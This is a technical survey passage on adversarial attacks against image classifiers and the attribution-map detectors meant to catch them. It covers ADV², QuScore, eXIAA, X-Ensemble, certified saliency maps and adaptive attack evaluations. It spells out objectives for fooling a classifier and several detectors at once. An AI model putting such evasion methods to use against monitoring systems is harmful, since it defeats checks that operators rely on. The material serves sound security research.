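The gradient map is built from such slopes, multiplied by the network's weights. If a change to the image raises this neuron's input from -0.10 to -0.05, the ReLU's slope stays at 0, which gives no sign that the neuron is close to switching on. The softplus slope rises from 0.27 to 0.38, which is enough to show whether the change moves the map in the right direction.

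The finished image still has to work on the original ReLU network, and it did in both sets of experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues had described the substitution in 2017, a year before Zhang, Yang and colleagues published their detector.

### A wrong label and a chosen map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, took on the harder task of forcing a wrong label and a chosen map at the same time. Their attack, ADV², solves

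$$\min_{x'} \; -\log F(x')_t + \lambda\,\|\phi(x') - m\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $t$ is the wrong label, $m$ is the map the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the map matters relative to the label. In the main experiment, $m$ is the map of the unaltered photograph, so the map of a mislabelled dog should still highlight the dog. The attacker has full access to the classifier and the attribution method.

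The attacks targeted four kinds of map: the gradient map, Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask, class activation mapping (CAM) and RTS. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, weights the grids of the last convolutional layer by the classifier's final weights. RTS is a separate network that learns to produce a mask in a single pass.

For the gradient map, Zhang and colleagues again replace the ReLU's slope with a smooth function, arguing that the second derivatives are all zero. That is true for class scores, but their map uses the class probability, and the softmax adds some curvature. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of that class's lead in score. Changing the image within a flat piece can therefore make the whole map brighter or dimmer but can't change which pixels stand out. More classes allow a little more variation, but the signal still fades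 as the classifier becomes confident.

CAM is easier to attack because it uses activations, which respond directly to the image. Grad-CAM uses activations too, but multiplies them by averaged gradients. Those averages barely respond to small changes in the image, but the activations do, and the attack also worked on Grad-CAM.

The deletion mask poses a different problem, because the map is itself the result of a search. The attack becomes an optimisation with another one inside it:

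$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(x', m^*(x')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad m^*(x') = \arg\min_{m'} \; \ell_{\text{map}}(m'; x')$$

$L$ is the ADV² loss, and $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is the loss that defines the best mask. In principle, the attacker has to repeat the whole mask search, 300 steps in Fong and Vedaldi's version, to see how one change to the image affects the best mask. An exact formula describes how the best mask changes with the image, but it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which has 784 rows and columns for a 28 by 28 mask. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation, alternating between improving the mask for the current image and changing the image. They base each change to the image on where the next part of the mask search would lead.

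### How closely the maps matched

Zhang and colleagues attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each that the classifier had labelled correctly, with a random wrong label as the target. The distances in the table are for ResNet-50 and show the average difference per pixel between the altered image's map and the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

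| Map | Wrong label reached, ResNet / DenseNet | Distance, ordinary PGD | Distance, ADV² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 100% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Deletion mask | 98% / 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Attacks that also controlled the map changed the label almost as often as attacks on the label alone. They don't seem to have needed a larger perturbation, since Zhang and colleagues give a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) for ordinary PGD and no separate limit for ADV².

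They also measured overlap by marking the important pixels in each map and dividing the number marked in both maps by the number marked in either. Under ADV², the average overlap with the clean map was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. On ResNet-50, the average for the deletion mask was 0.21 under PGD and 0.65 under ADV², and for RTS it was 0.29 under PGD and 0.93 under ADV². Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible if its overlap exceeds 0.5, a cut-off they borrow from object detection. An average of 0.65 could still include many images below that cut-off, and the success rates in the table don't show how many because they are based only on the label.

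The results also held outside ImageNet. On a competition-winning classifier that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, the average overlap exceeded 0.62 for every method. A doctor who checked the map to see whether the classifier had relied on the lesion would have little reason to suspect an attack.

The gain was smallest for gradient maps, which also had the lowest overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attack that uses the gradient to change the label cannot easily leave the gradient unchanged. Part of the reason may be that PGD had disturbed these maps less to begin with, by 0.10 compared with 0.22 or more for the others. ADV² removed 60% of that disturbance from gradient maps, compared with 68% to 95% from the others.

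### Why the map doesn't constrain the label

Zhang and colleagues argue that a map describes only part of how a classifier reaches its decision. The gradient map shows sensitivity to tiny changes, the deletion mask shows the effect of removing parts of the image, and CAM shows activity in one late layer. An attacker only has to make the part that the map describes look normal. Zhang and colleagues also found that an image tailored to one method's map rarely looked normal under another method, and they suggest using several methods together as a defense.

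An attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, but a CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 49 cells before enlargement, so many different images can share nearly the same map. A gradient map has as many entries as the image has values, or a third as many after the colour channels are combined, which may be another reason it was harder to control.

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues chose a target label and a target map independently at random. If the two were tightly linked, most such pairs should be impossible to produce. The target map was a rectangle or circle of ones at a random position, with zeros everywhere else. ADV² reached the wrong label for 99% to 100% of images. The table shows how close the maps came to the target.

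| Map | Distance to the random target | Distance to the clean map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Deletion mask | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 0.07 | 0.49 |

For CAM, RTS and the deletion mask, this is strong evidence that the attacker can choose the label and the map separately. The evidence is much weaker for gradient maps, because the final map was only somewhat closer to the target than to the original. Some of the remaining distance from the target may be unavoidable, since a gradient map can hardly be equally bright throughout a rectangle. Dombrowski and colleagues got gradient maps to resemble their targets closely, but those targets were real maps of other photographs, and the attack didn't have to change the label.

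In a second test, the target map came from a clean image whose class differed from the wrong label. ADV² reached the wrong label every time, and the resulting maps looked very similar to the targets.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to integrated gradients. Because the scores of such a map add up to the change in class probability from the reference, two maps for class $t$ with the same reference must satisfy

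$$F(x')_t - F(x)_t \;\le\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_1$$

The more an attack raises the probability of the wrong class, the more the map for that class must change in total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum change may be too small to stop an attack. Even a rise in probability from 0 to 1 requires an average change of less than 0.00001 per value in a map with 150,528 values. The minimum also applies to two maps for the same class, whereas a detector uses the map for the predicted class. If an attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "goose", the detector uses the dog map before the attack and the goose map after it. Those two maps can have the same total, so the minimum doesn't require them to differ at all.

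### Resembling a clean map is not the same as evading a detector

ADV² makes an adversarial image's map resemble the clean image's map, but a detector doesn't have the clean map for comparison. A trained detector might detect small differences that an overlap score ignores, especially in gradient maps, where the match was poorest. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a detector such as Fong and Vedaldi's AlexNet, and an overlap of 0.65 doesn't show whether it would classify the masks that ADV² produces as clean.

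Ko and Lim's detector might detect an attack even if it perfectly copies the original image's map. If the attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the detector compares the map with those of clean 8s, so the attacker would do better to copy the map of a clean 8. ADV² allows this because $m$ can be any map.

Zhang and colleagues tested one detector, feature squeezing, which does not use attribution maps. The table shows the share of images that each simplification method caught on ResNet-50. The "adaptive" columns are for a version of ADV² whose objective also requires the simplified image to get a similar prediction.

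| Simplification | PGD | ADV², deletion mask | Adaptive | ADV², RTS | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-bit colour | 92% | 84% | 12% | 94% | 29% |
| 3-bit colour | 73% | 89% | 36% | 88% | 14% |
| Local smoothing | 97% | 99% | 17% | 99% | 3% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52% | 75% | 52% | 75% | 29% |

Making the map look normal gave the attacker little or no protection here, and in several rows the ADV² images were easier to detect than the PGD ones. Detection rates fell sharply once the attacker added a term aimed at the detector. The average overlap of the maps barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.61 for the deletion mask and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS. Zhang and colleagues don't give false positive rates, so it isn't clear how useful the detector was in the first place.

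The same reasoning applies to a detector that does read maps. As in the adaptive attack on ML-LOO, the attacker has to include the detector's score in the objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{label}}(x') + c\,\max\big(s(x') - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

The attacker then doesn't need to match a clean map. Doing so might provide a good starting point, but the attacker can stop as soon as the score is below the threshold, whatever the map looks like. ADV² shows that an attacker can adjust the map while keeping the label wrong, which makes success against such detectors more plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the attacker would succeed.

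### Attacks without access to the classifier

ADV² requires the classifier's parameters. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents QuScore, which also aims to produce a wrong label with a clean-looking map, but only requires the attacker to submit images and read the class probabilities. QuScore starts with a joint attack much like ADV² on a different network that the attacker controls, limiting the changes to edges in the important parts of the picture.

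The resulting images form the starting population for a genetic algorithm. At each step, the algorithm picks two of them and runs both through the target classifier to see which is closer to being misclassified. It then mixes their pixels, makes a few random changes, and tests the result. The search ends when the target classifier gives a wrong label.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues report success rates of 95% to 100% with an average of about 150 queries, using four classifiers and both CAM and gradient maps. They also report more than 80% similarity between the adversarial and clean maps. A shorter paper from the same team, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023), tests the attack with CAM alone on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It reports success rates of 99% and 100%, with averages of 210 and 189 queries.

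The success rates again refer to the label. The attacker never sees the target's maps, and the genetic search scores candidates only by classification loss, so any resemblance to a clean map has to carry over from the first network. It often does, which is a problem for detectors based on maps. But the attacker can't check or correct the map, and a system with a detector would also inspect the roughly 150 queries that lead up to the final image.

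*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), from the same team, also seeks a wrong label with a clean-looking map, but uses one fixed perturbation for a whole class. In one example, the perturbation makes the classifier label dogs as geese without changing its labels for tractors and wolves. The attacker computes the perturbation once and can then add it to any picture of a dog. The attack worked on 74% of images on average, with an average confidence of 0.78 in the wrong label. For the black-box version, the attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target model's outputs and then attacks the substitute.

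### Disturbing the map in one step

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) returns to the first aim of changing the map while keeping the label. The attack needs the classifier's predictions and maps but not its parameters, and it uses no optimisation. It takes a picture that the classifier confidently assigns to the original image's second most likely class and computes that picture's map. It then faintly blends the picture's highest-scoring parts into the original image.

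The experiments used one image from each of 500 ImageNet classes and two models, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer called ViT-B16. The next table gives results for gradient maps when the attack blends in the top 10% of positively scored values at a weight of 3%, so no value changes by more than 3% of the brightness range. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total of the original map. The comparison adds random noise instead.

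| Network | Change in map, eXIAA | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, eXIAA | Change in confidence, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 49% | 40% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 50% | 24% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that their method significantly outperforms noise. It does on the transformer, but on ResNet-18 its advantage is small and sometimes disappears. With DeepLIFT SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, noise changed the ResNet-18 maps more than the attack did whenever only the top 1% or 5% of values were involved. Gradient maps of this network seem so unstable that almost any small disturbance alters them.

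The attack also gives no control over what the new map looks like, so it isn't a way to hide a wrong label from a detector. It could be more useful for causing false alarms. An attacker could disturb the maps of legitimate images until the detector rejected them, even though the classifier would have labelled every image correctly. Pesce and colleagues don't test this, and a detector that tolerates ordinary noise on ResNet-18 would probably also tolerate much of the attack's effect on that model.

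## Combining attribution methods and hardening the maps

An attacker who uses ADV² has to choose which attribution method to fool. A defender could therefore check maps from several methods, or make a single map harder to manipulate. Researchers have tried both, but most of their tests don't include an attacker who targets the whole defence at once, which is the most important case.

### How well a disguise carries over to other methods

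In the ADV² experiments, Zhang and colleagues took images whose maps looked normal under one attribution method and computed their maps under three others. For ResNet-50, the table shows the average difference per pixel from the clean image's map, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each column covers one attack, and the last covers ordinary PGD, which does not optimize the map.

| Map | Aimed at gradient map | Aimed at CAM | Aimed at deletion mask | Aimed at RTS | PGD |
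| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Deletion mask | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Each attack works well on its own target, but the other maps mostly look about as abnormal as they do under PGD. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disguise transfers poorly, but the attack on CAM did remove about 40% of the disturbance that PGD causes in RTS maps and about a third of that in deletion masks. The attack on the deletion mask made RTS maps far worse, though the reported figure, 0.74, is so far above the others that it may be a misprint.

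Poor transfer shows only that an attack aimed at one method rarely fools another. Suppose one detector rejects an image if a measurement $a$ exceeds 1, and another rejects it if $b$ exceeds 1. An ordinary attack produces $a = 3$ and $b = 3$. An attack aimed at the first detector gives (0, 3) and one aimed at the second gives (3, 0), so neither transfers. If different pixels control $a$ and $b$, an attack on both may easily reach (0, 0). If $a + b$ can never fall below 3, no attack can evade both. The transfer results are the same in either case, so we can't use them to determine whether an attack could evade both detectors.

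To find out, someone has to run an attack with a term for every detector:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{label}}(x') + \sum_k c_k \max\big(s_k(x') - \tau_k,\; 0\big)$$

An attacker may have plenty of room to fool several attribution methods at once. A CAM map has 49 cells and a deletion mask has 784 values, so an attacker who copied both exactly would have to meet 833 conditions using an image with 150,528 values. The perturbation budget could still rule out the attack, and a gradient map would add tens of thousands of conditions. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could optimise against all the methods together, but they leave that experiment to later work. They also point out that different methods can give different maps for the same image, which makes it hard to decide how to combine them.

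### Five small detectors and a random forest

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built such a combination, X-Ensemble, in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*. Four of its five detectors each take one map for the predicted class: the gradient map, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The fifth takes the image itself. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

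Each detector is a small convolutional network that outputs three probabilities: that the image is clean, that it was attacked under an $L_2$ limit, and that it was attacked under an $L_\infty$ limit. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, uses the 15 probabilities from the five detectors to decide whether to reject the image. X-Ensemble then tries to repair rejected images by adding random noise to some of their highest-scoring pixels.

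The next table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 for detectors tested on oblivious attacks, after training on the same kinds of attack. DDN is another attack that looks for a small $L_2$ change.

| Attack | Image only | Gradient map | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LRP | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
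| DeepFool | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DDN | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Many evaluations of map-based detectors lack the comparison in the "image only" column. For FGSM and PGD, the maps add almost nothing to what a network can learn from the pixels. For the three attacks that make smaller changes, the maps help a lot. Guided backpropagation, for example, raises the AUC for DeepFool from 0.83 to 0.99. The forest is never much better than its best member, but the best member varies by attack, so combining them still helps an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect.

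The choice of training attacks matters as much for X-Ensemble as it did for other trained detectors. When trained only on FGSM images, X-Ensemble had an AUC of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini-Wagner and DDN attacks, no better than guessing. When trained only on DeepFool images, it scored 0.39 to 0.50 on PGD. Training on both FGSM and DeepFool raised the AUC to at least 0.98 on all of these attacks, and to 0.83 on an attack that changes a single pixel.

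X-Ensemble did worse when the attacker had no access to the target classifier and made the images on a substitute network. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was then only 0.79 to 0.82 for attacks with an $L_2$ limit. Wang and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often, but these figures cover only the images that fooled the classifier.

### Attacking one member at a time

Wang and colleagues chose a random forest partly because it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. They knew of no algorithm that attacks random forests directly, so they attacked one member at a time and checked whether the resulting images also evaded the others. The table shows the evasion rates on CIFAR-10.

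| Attack aimed at | Evades that member | Evades the forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image only | 98% | 34% |
| Gradient map | 69% | 27% |
| Guided backpropagation | 63% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 98% | 28% |

Only about 10% of the images that evaded the forest also fooled the target classifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that fooling the whole system is very hard. But they describe these attacks as aimed at a member detector, and don't mention an objective term for the classifier's label. If the attacks had no such term, it isn't surprising that the images rarely changed the label.

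An attacker also doesn't need the forest's gradient, because the forest's output depends only on the 15 numbers it receives. If an image makes all five networks produce outputs typical of clean images, the forest should accept it. The attacker can write a single loss for those five networks and the classifier. The attacker could also run a label-only method such as the Boundary attack against the complete system, since it requires no gradients.

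The differences in evasion rate between members are probably due partly to the attack. A detector that takes the image directly as input has an ordinary gradient, and so does one that uses integrated gradients, because that map multiplies averaged derivatives by the pixel values. Both were evaded 98% of the time. The gradient map and guided backpropagation depend on the image only through the network's derivatives, so an attack on them needs smoothed ReLUs. If this attack didn't smooth the ReLUs, the lower evasion rates of 69% and 63% may reflect missing second derivatives more than real robustness.

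Wang and colleagues left LRP out as a target because they couldn't differentiate it twice. Zhang and colleagues argue that the smoothing they used on gradient maps extends to LRP. Even without that extension, images aimed at integrated gradients evaded the LRP detector 63% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Nobody appears to have published an attack on all of X-Ensemble's members at once, so its resistance to such an attack is unknown.

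### Rejecting an image on a single objection

Vardhan and colleagues (2021) observe in *ExAD* that existing detectors work fairly well until the attacker knows about them. ExAD has a separate detector for each combination of class and attribution method. It rejects an image if any detector for the predicted class finds its map abnormal, so an adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and every attribution method at the same time. Vardhan and colleagues report that ExAD detects six oblivious attacks effectively on three image collections, but only that it shows promise in limiting white-box attacks.

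Rejecting an image when any detector flags it makes evasion harder, but it also increases false alarms. Five detectors that each reject 5% of clean images would together reject 23% if their errors were independent. To keep the total at 5%, each detector could reject only about 1%, and the looser thresholds would make each one easier to evade. If the errors overlap, fewer clean images are rejected, but then the detectors probably respond to similar features and the extra ones add less protection.

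### Training a map to react to an attack

Zhang and colleagues also tried to harden a single method, RTS, whose maps come from a separate trained network $g$. They call the technique adversarial interpretation distillation. It alternates between the usual RTS training and minimising

$$\ell_{\text{AID}} = -\,\|g(x) - g(x')\|_1$$

where $x'$ is an ADV² version of the clean image $x$. Because of the minus sign, the training pushes the two maps apart. This may seem an odd way to harden a map, but ADV² succeeds by keeping the map the same while the label changes. The training penalises exactly that.

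To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues added random noise at two levels, which made the classifier mislabel 3% and 30% of the test images. On mislabelled images, the retrained network's maps changed much more than those of ordinary RTS. ADV² also failed to make the maps of its images resemble the clean ones, while the maps of clean images barely changed. Zhang and colleagues report these results mostly as example pictures and distances between maps, and they give no detection rate.

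A larger distance from the original's map helps a detector only if the adversarial image's map also looks unusual on its own. The retrained network is in effect a trained detector that outputs a picture. Like other trained detectors, it may miss attacks unlike the ADV² images it was trained on, and an attacker could try to evade it by aiming for a typical map of the wrong class instead of the original's map. The technique also works only with mapping methods that have their own trainable parameters. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps are computed directly from the classifier, so changing how they behave requires retraining the classifier.

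### Retraining the classifier with its own maps

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, do retrain the classifier, but to make it label attacked images correctly, not to detect them. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x')\big) + \lambda_4\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\Big] + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(\phi(x), M(x)\big) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

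where $x'$ is a PGD version of $x$ and $\phi$ is the Grad-CAM map. The bracket penalises changes in the class probabilities and in the map. The next term pulls the map towards a guide $M(x)$ that is supposed to mark the important parts of the picture, and the last one trains on blends of images from the same class.

Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the picture as the guide so that they don't have to pay people to outline objects. This treats bright pixels as important, so it would be a poor guide for a dark object on a bright background, such as a black dog in snow.

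The method was much more accurate under PGD than the other training methods tested. With a budget of 0.02, it labelled 42% to 98% of attacked images correctly across eight sets of photographs, compared with 4% to 77% for the best competitor on each set. The next table shows how accuracy under PGD changes when parts of the loss are removed, using pictures from wildlife cameras at four locations.

| Location | Ordinary training | Guide, no adversarial term | Adversarial term, no guide | Full method |
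| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 10% | 36% | 54% | 55% |
| 43 | 16% | 19% | 50% | 48% |
| 46 | 4% | 4% | 43% | 42% |
| 100 | 12% | 27% | 62% | 55% |

Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial term. Dropping the guide raised the average accuracy over all eight sets from 56.5% to 58.1%, and accuracy was at least as high without it on six of them. None of these versions removes only the penalty on changes in the map, so they don't show whether keeping the map stable adds anything to ordinary adversarial training.

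A related method uses LIME, which hides parts of an image, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as attribution scores. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to find features that look irrelevant or unstable, masks them, and penalises the classifier's sensitivity to them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 rose from 44% to 71%. But the method also includes adversarial training with FGSM, and the baseline had not gone through the refinement, so it is unclear how much the maps helped.

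Neither project tests a detector, and stable maps may make detection harder. Chen and colleagues train the classifier to produce similar maps for a clean image and its attacked version, whereas distillation makes the two maps less similar. Some attacks will still change the label, and a detector that looks for abnormal maps would then have less evidence of them.

### What a certified map guarantees

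Testing a map against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) instead prove that parts of a map won't change under any perturbation within a given $L_2$ radius.

They first label each pixel by whether its score is among the top $K$% in the image. They then make 100 copies of the image with random Gaussian noise, compute a map for each, and count how often each pixel gets each label. If they can establish with high confidence that a pixel would get the same label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, they certify that label. Otherwise they abstain.

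The guarantee works because a small shift in the image can't change the distribution of its noisy copies very much. If an answer has probability $p$ at $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, its probability after a perturbation $\delta$ is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, this stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$. Within that radius, the certified answer remains the majority answer. Because the probabilities come from samples, Anani and colleagues state the result with 99.9% confidence.

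A radius of 0.10 is very small for a photograph. An attack that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 has an $L_2$ size of about 12, roughly 120 times that radius. More noise would extend the radius but also make the maps less stable. More agreement between the noisy copies would also extend it, but to at most about 0.22, even if all 100 copies gave the same answer.

The main drawback is having to compute 100 maps per image, which is why Anani and colleagues tested only 100 images. Computing 100 gradient maps is feasible, but a single leave-one-out map of a photograph already requires running the classifier tens of thousands of times.

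The share of a map that could be certified depended strongly on the attribution method. On ResNet-18, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost no certifiable pixels when computed for the input image. LRP did much better, and RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, did best. Computing maps at the network's last spatial layer, as Grad-CAM normally does, made them more stable. At that layer, the gradient map and guided backpropagation also had high certification rates, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, which makes them useless for detection.

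### Why a stable map doesn't expose an attack

Anani and colleagues want to stop an attacker from changing the map while the label stays correct. A detector has to catch images with a wrong label, and a guarantee that the map stays the same can prevent this. Suppose that every pixel of a clean image's map has a certified answer, and that the detector uses only these majority answers. An adversarial image within the certified radius then has the same map as the clean image, so a detector that accepts the clean image must also accept the adversarial one.

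This assumes that the procedure always maps the class the classifier predicts. If it instead certifies the map for one fixed class, such as "dog", an attack that changes the label to "goose" makes the detector use the goose map, which the certificate doesn't cover. The detector may or may not reject the image.

A guarantee for detection would have to take a different form. For a clean image $x$ with true label $y$, it would have to establish that

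$$C(x') = y \quad \text{or} \quad s(x') > \tau \qquad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

A certified saliency map does not prove that the system will either correctly label or reject every image within the perturbation budget. Proving that is closely tied to making the classifier itself robust.

A certified map could prevent false alarms. An attacker may want the detector to reject legitimate images, by disturbing their maps without changing their labels, but can't change the certified pixels while staying within the radius. At a radius of 0.10 this protection is slight, since changing a dozen colour values by 3% of the brightness range already exceeds that radius.

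## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Designers of map-based detectors have mostly tested them on oblivious attacks. A high score on such a test shows that the detector recognises the images a few published programs produce. It is little evidence of security, because an attacker can produce other images.

Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions of one picture. PGD returns one of them, and its objective doesn't include the detector's score. A 99% detection rate against PGD is measured only on the versions PGD returns, but an attacker needs only one version that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. AmI, for example, rejected nearly every attempt in Carlini's attack, yet his search found an undetected image for every photograph.

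### Ten detectors, three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, none of them based on attribution maps, against oblivious, black-box and white-box attackers. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported even against the oblivious attacker, who doesn't account for the detector, and the only change was a stronger attack. One detector, a small network that takes the classifier's inner activations as input, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, while rejecting 28% of clean ones.

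White-box attacks then evaded all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple images. The table shows the average $L_2$ change an attacker needed with and without some of the detectors.

| What the detector measures | Images | Change without detector | Change with detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output of a second network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
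| Output of a second network that reads inner activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| How typical the last hidden activations are of the class | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when neurons switch off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement when neurons switch off at random | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

People begin to notice the changes on MNIST at around 3.7, but even the fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 was invisible.

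The original tests had looked so good partly because they used weak attacks and partly because they used MNIST. One detector relied on a statistical pattern that came almost entirely from the border of each picture, which is black in nearly every clean digit and slightly brighter in a typical adversarial one. On CIFAR-10, the same detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images. ML-LOO's near-perfect results on MNIST may have a similar cause.

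A weak adaptive attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the random-neuron detector by merging it with the classifier into one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Its measurement used probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the other terms in the attack's objective. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random choices of neurons and searched for an image that fooled the network under all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

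Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much. Against the detector that uses inner activations, an attacker who trained a copy on different data evaded the original 84% of the time. Making the classifier more confident in the wrong label raised this to 98%, but required a 28% larger change to the image.

### Why the designers' own adaptive tests failed

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Its own attacks circumvented all thirteen defences it examines, even though it describes only three as lacking an adaptive test. Five of the thirteen detect or reject suspicious inputs. The attacks needed no new techniques.

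A common fault was a loss function that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence trains a separate detector for each class and consults only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts. Its designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, but that detector might not be the one consulted. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised that class's detector score. This reduced the share of images on which the defence withstood the attack from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%. For a second version of the defence, the share fell from 55% to 37%, which is worse than ordinary adversarial training.

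Other tests used too many terms. Yu and colleagues' detector rejects an image that noise disturbs too easily or that lies too far from a decision boundary, and their adaptive attack added up four losses with little tuning of the weights. Their PGD code also left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient, so the attack barely moved whenever the classifier was confident. Tramèr and colleagues avoided the combined loss altogether. They made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ and searched the straight line between it and the original $x$:

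$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

The search moved the point back towards $x$ if it was too far from the boundary, and towards $x'$ if noise disturbed it too easily. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images. The same search would take little effort to try on PASA, whose measurements can also shift in opposite directions under weak and strong attacks.

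Some attacks stopped too early, which made the defences they tested look more robust than they were. One defence that combines several networks had a published accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size cut that to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%, three restarts cut it to 7%, and repeated runs of a different algorithm cut it to zero.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

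Simple detectors do no better today. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked four standard detectors, two based on the classifier's outputs and two on its activations. Between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial images evaded them. On CIFAR-10 the AUCs were 0.006 to 0.03, which means the attack made nearly every adversarial image look more normal to the detectors than a typical clean one.

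Their own detector did better. They trained a second copy of the classifier on images built to fool both networks. The detector rejects an image if this copy gives too little probability to the classifier's label. The table shows the share of white-box attacks it caught. PGD had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had an $L_2$ budget of 3. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 resembles CIFAR-10 but has larger pictures.

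| Images | PGD, at 1% false positives | PGD, at 5% | Carlini-Wagner, at 1% | Carlini-Wagner, at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| SVHN | 25% | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 29% | 47% | 47% | 62% |

These figures are low compared with those from oblivious tests, but much more believable. The gain came from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, the share of attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to nearly 100%. The paper's other main idea, making the training images imitate the target class's typical activations, slightly reduced detection.

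Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't explain why STL-10 behaves so differently under the $L_2$ attack, but image size may account for it. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ change of only 1.7, so a budget of 3 allows much larger changes than those used to train the detector. For an image of 96 by 96 pixels, the size of STL-10 originals, the same change per value gives 5.2, so a budget of 3 is comparatively small.

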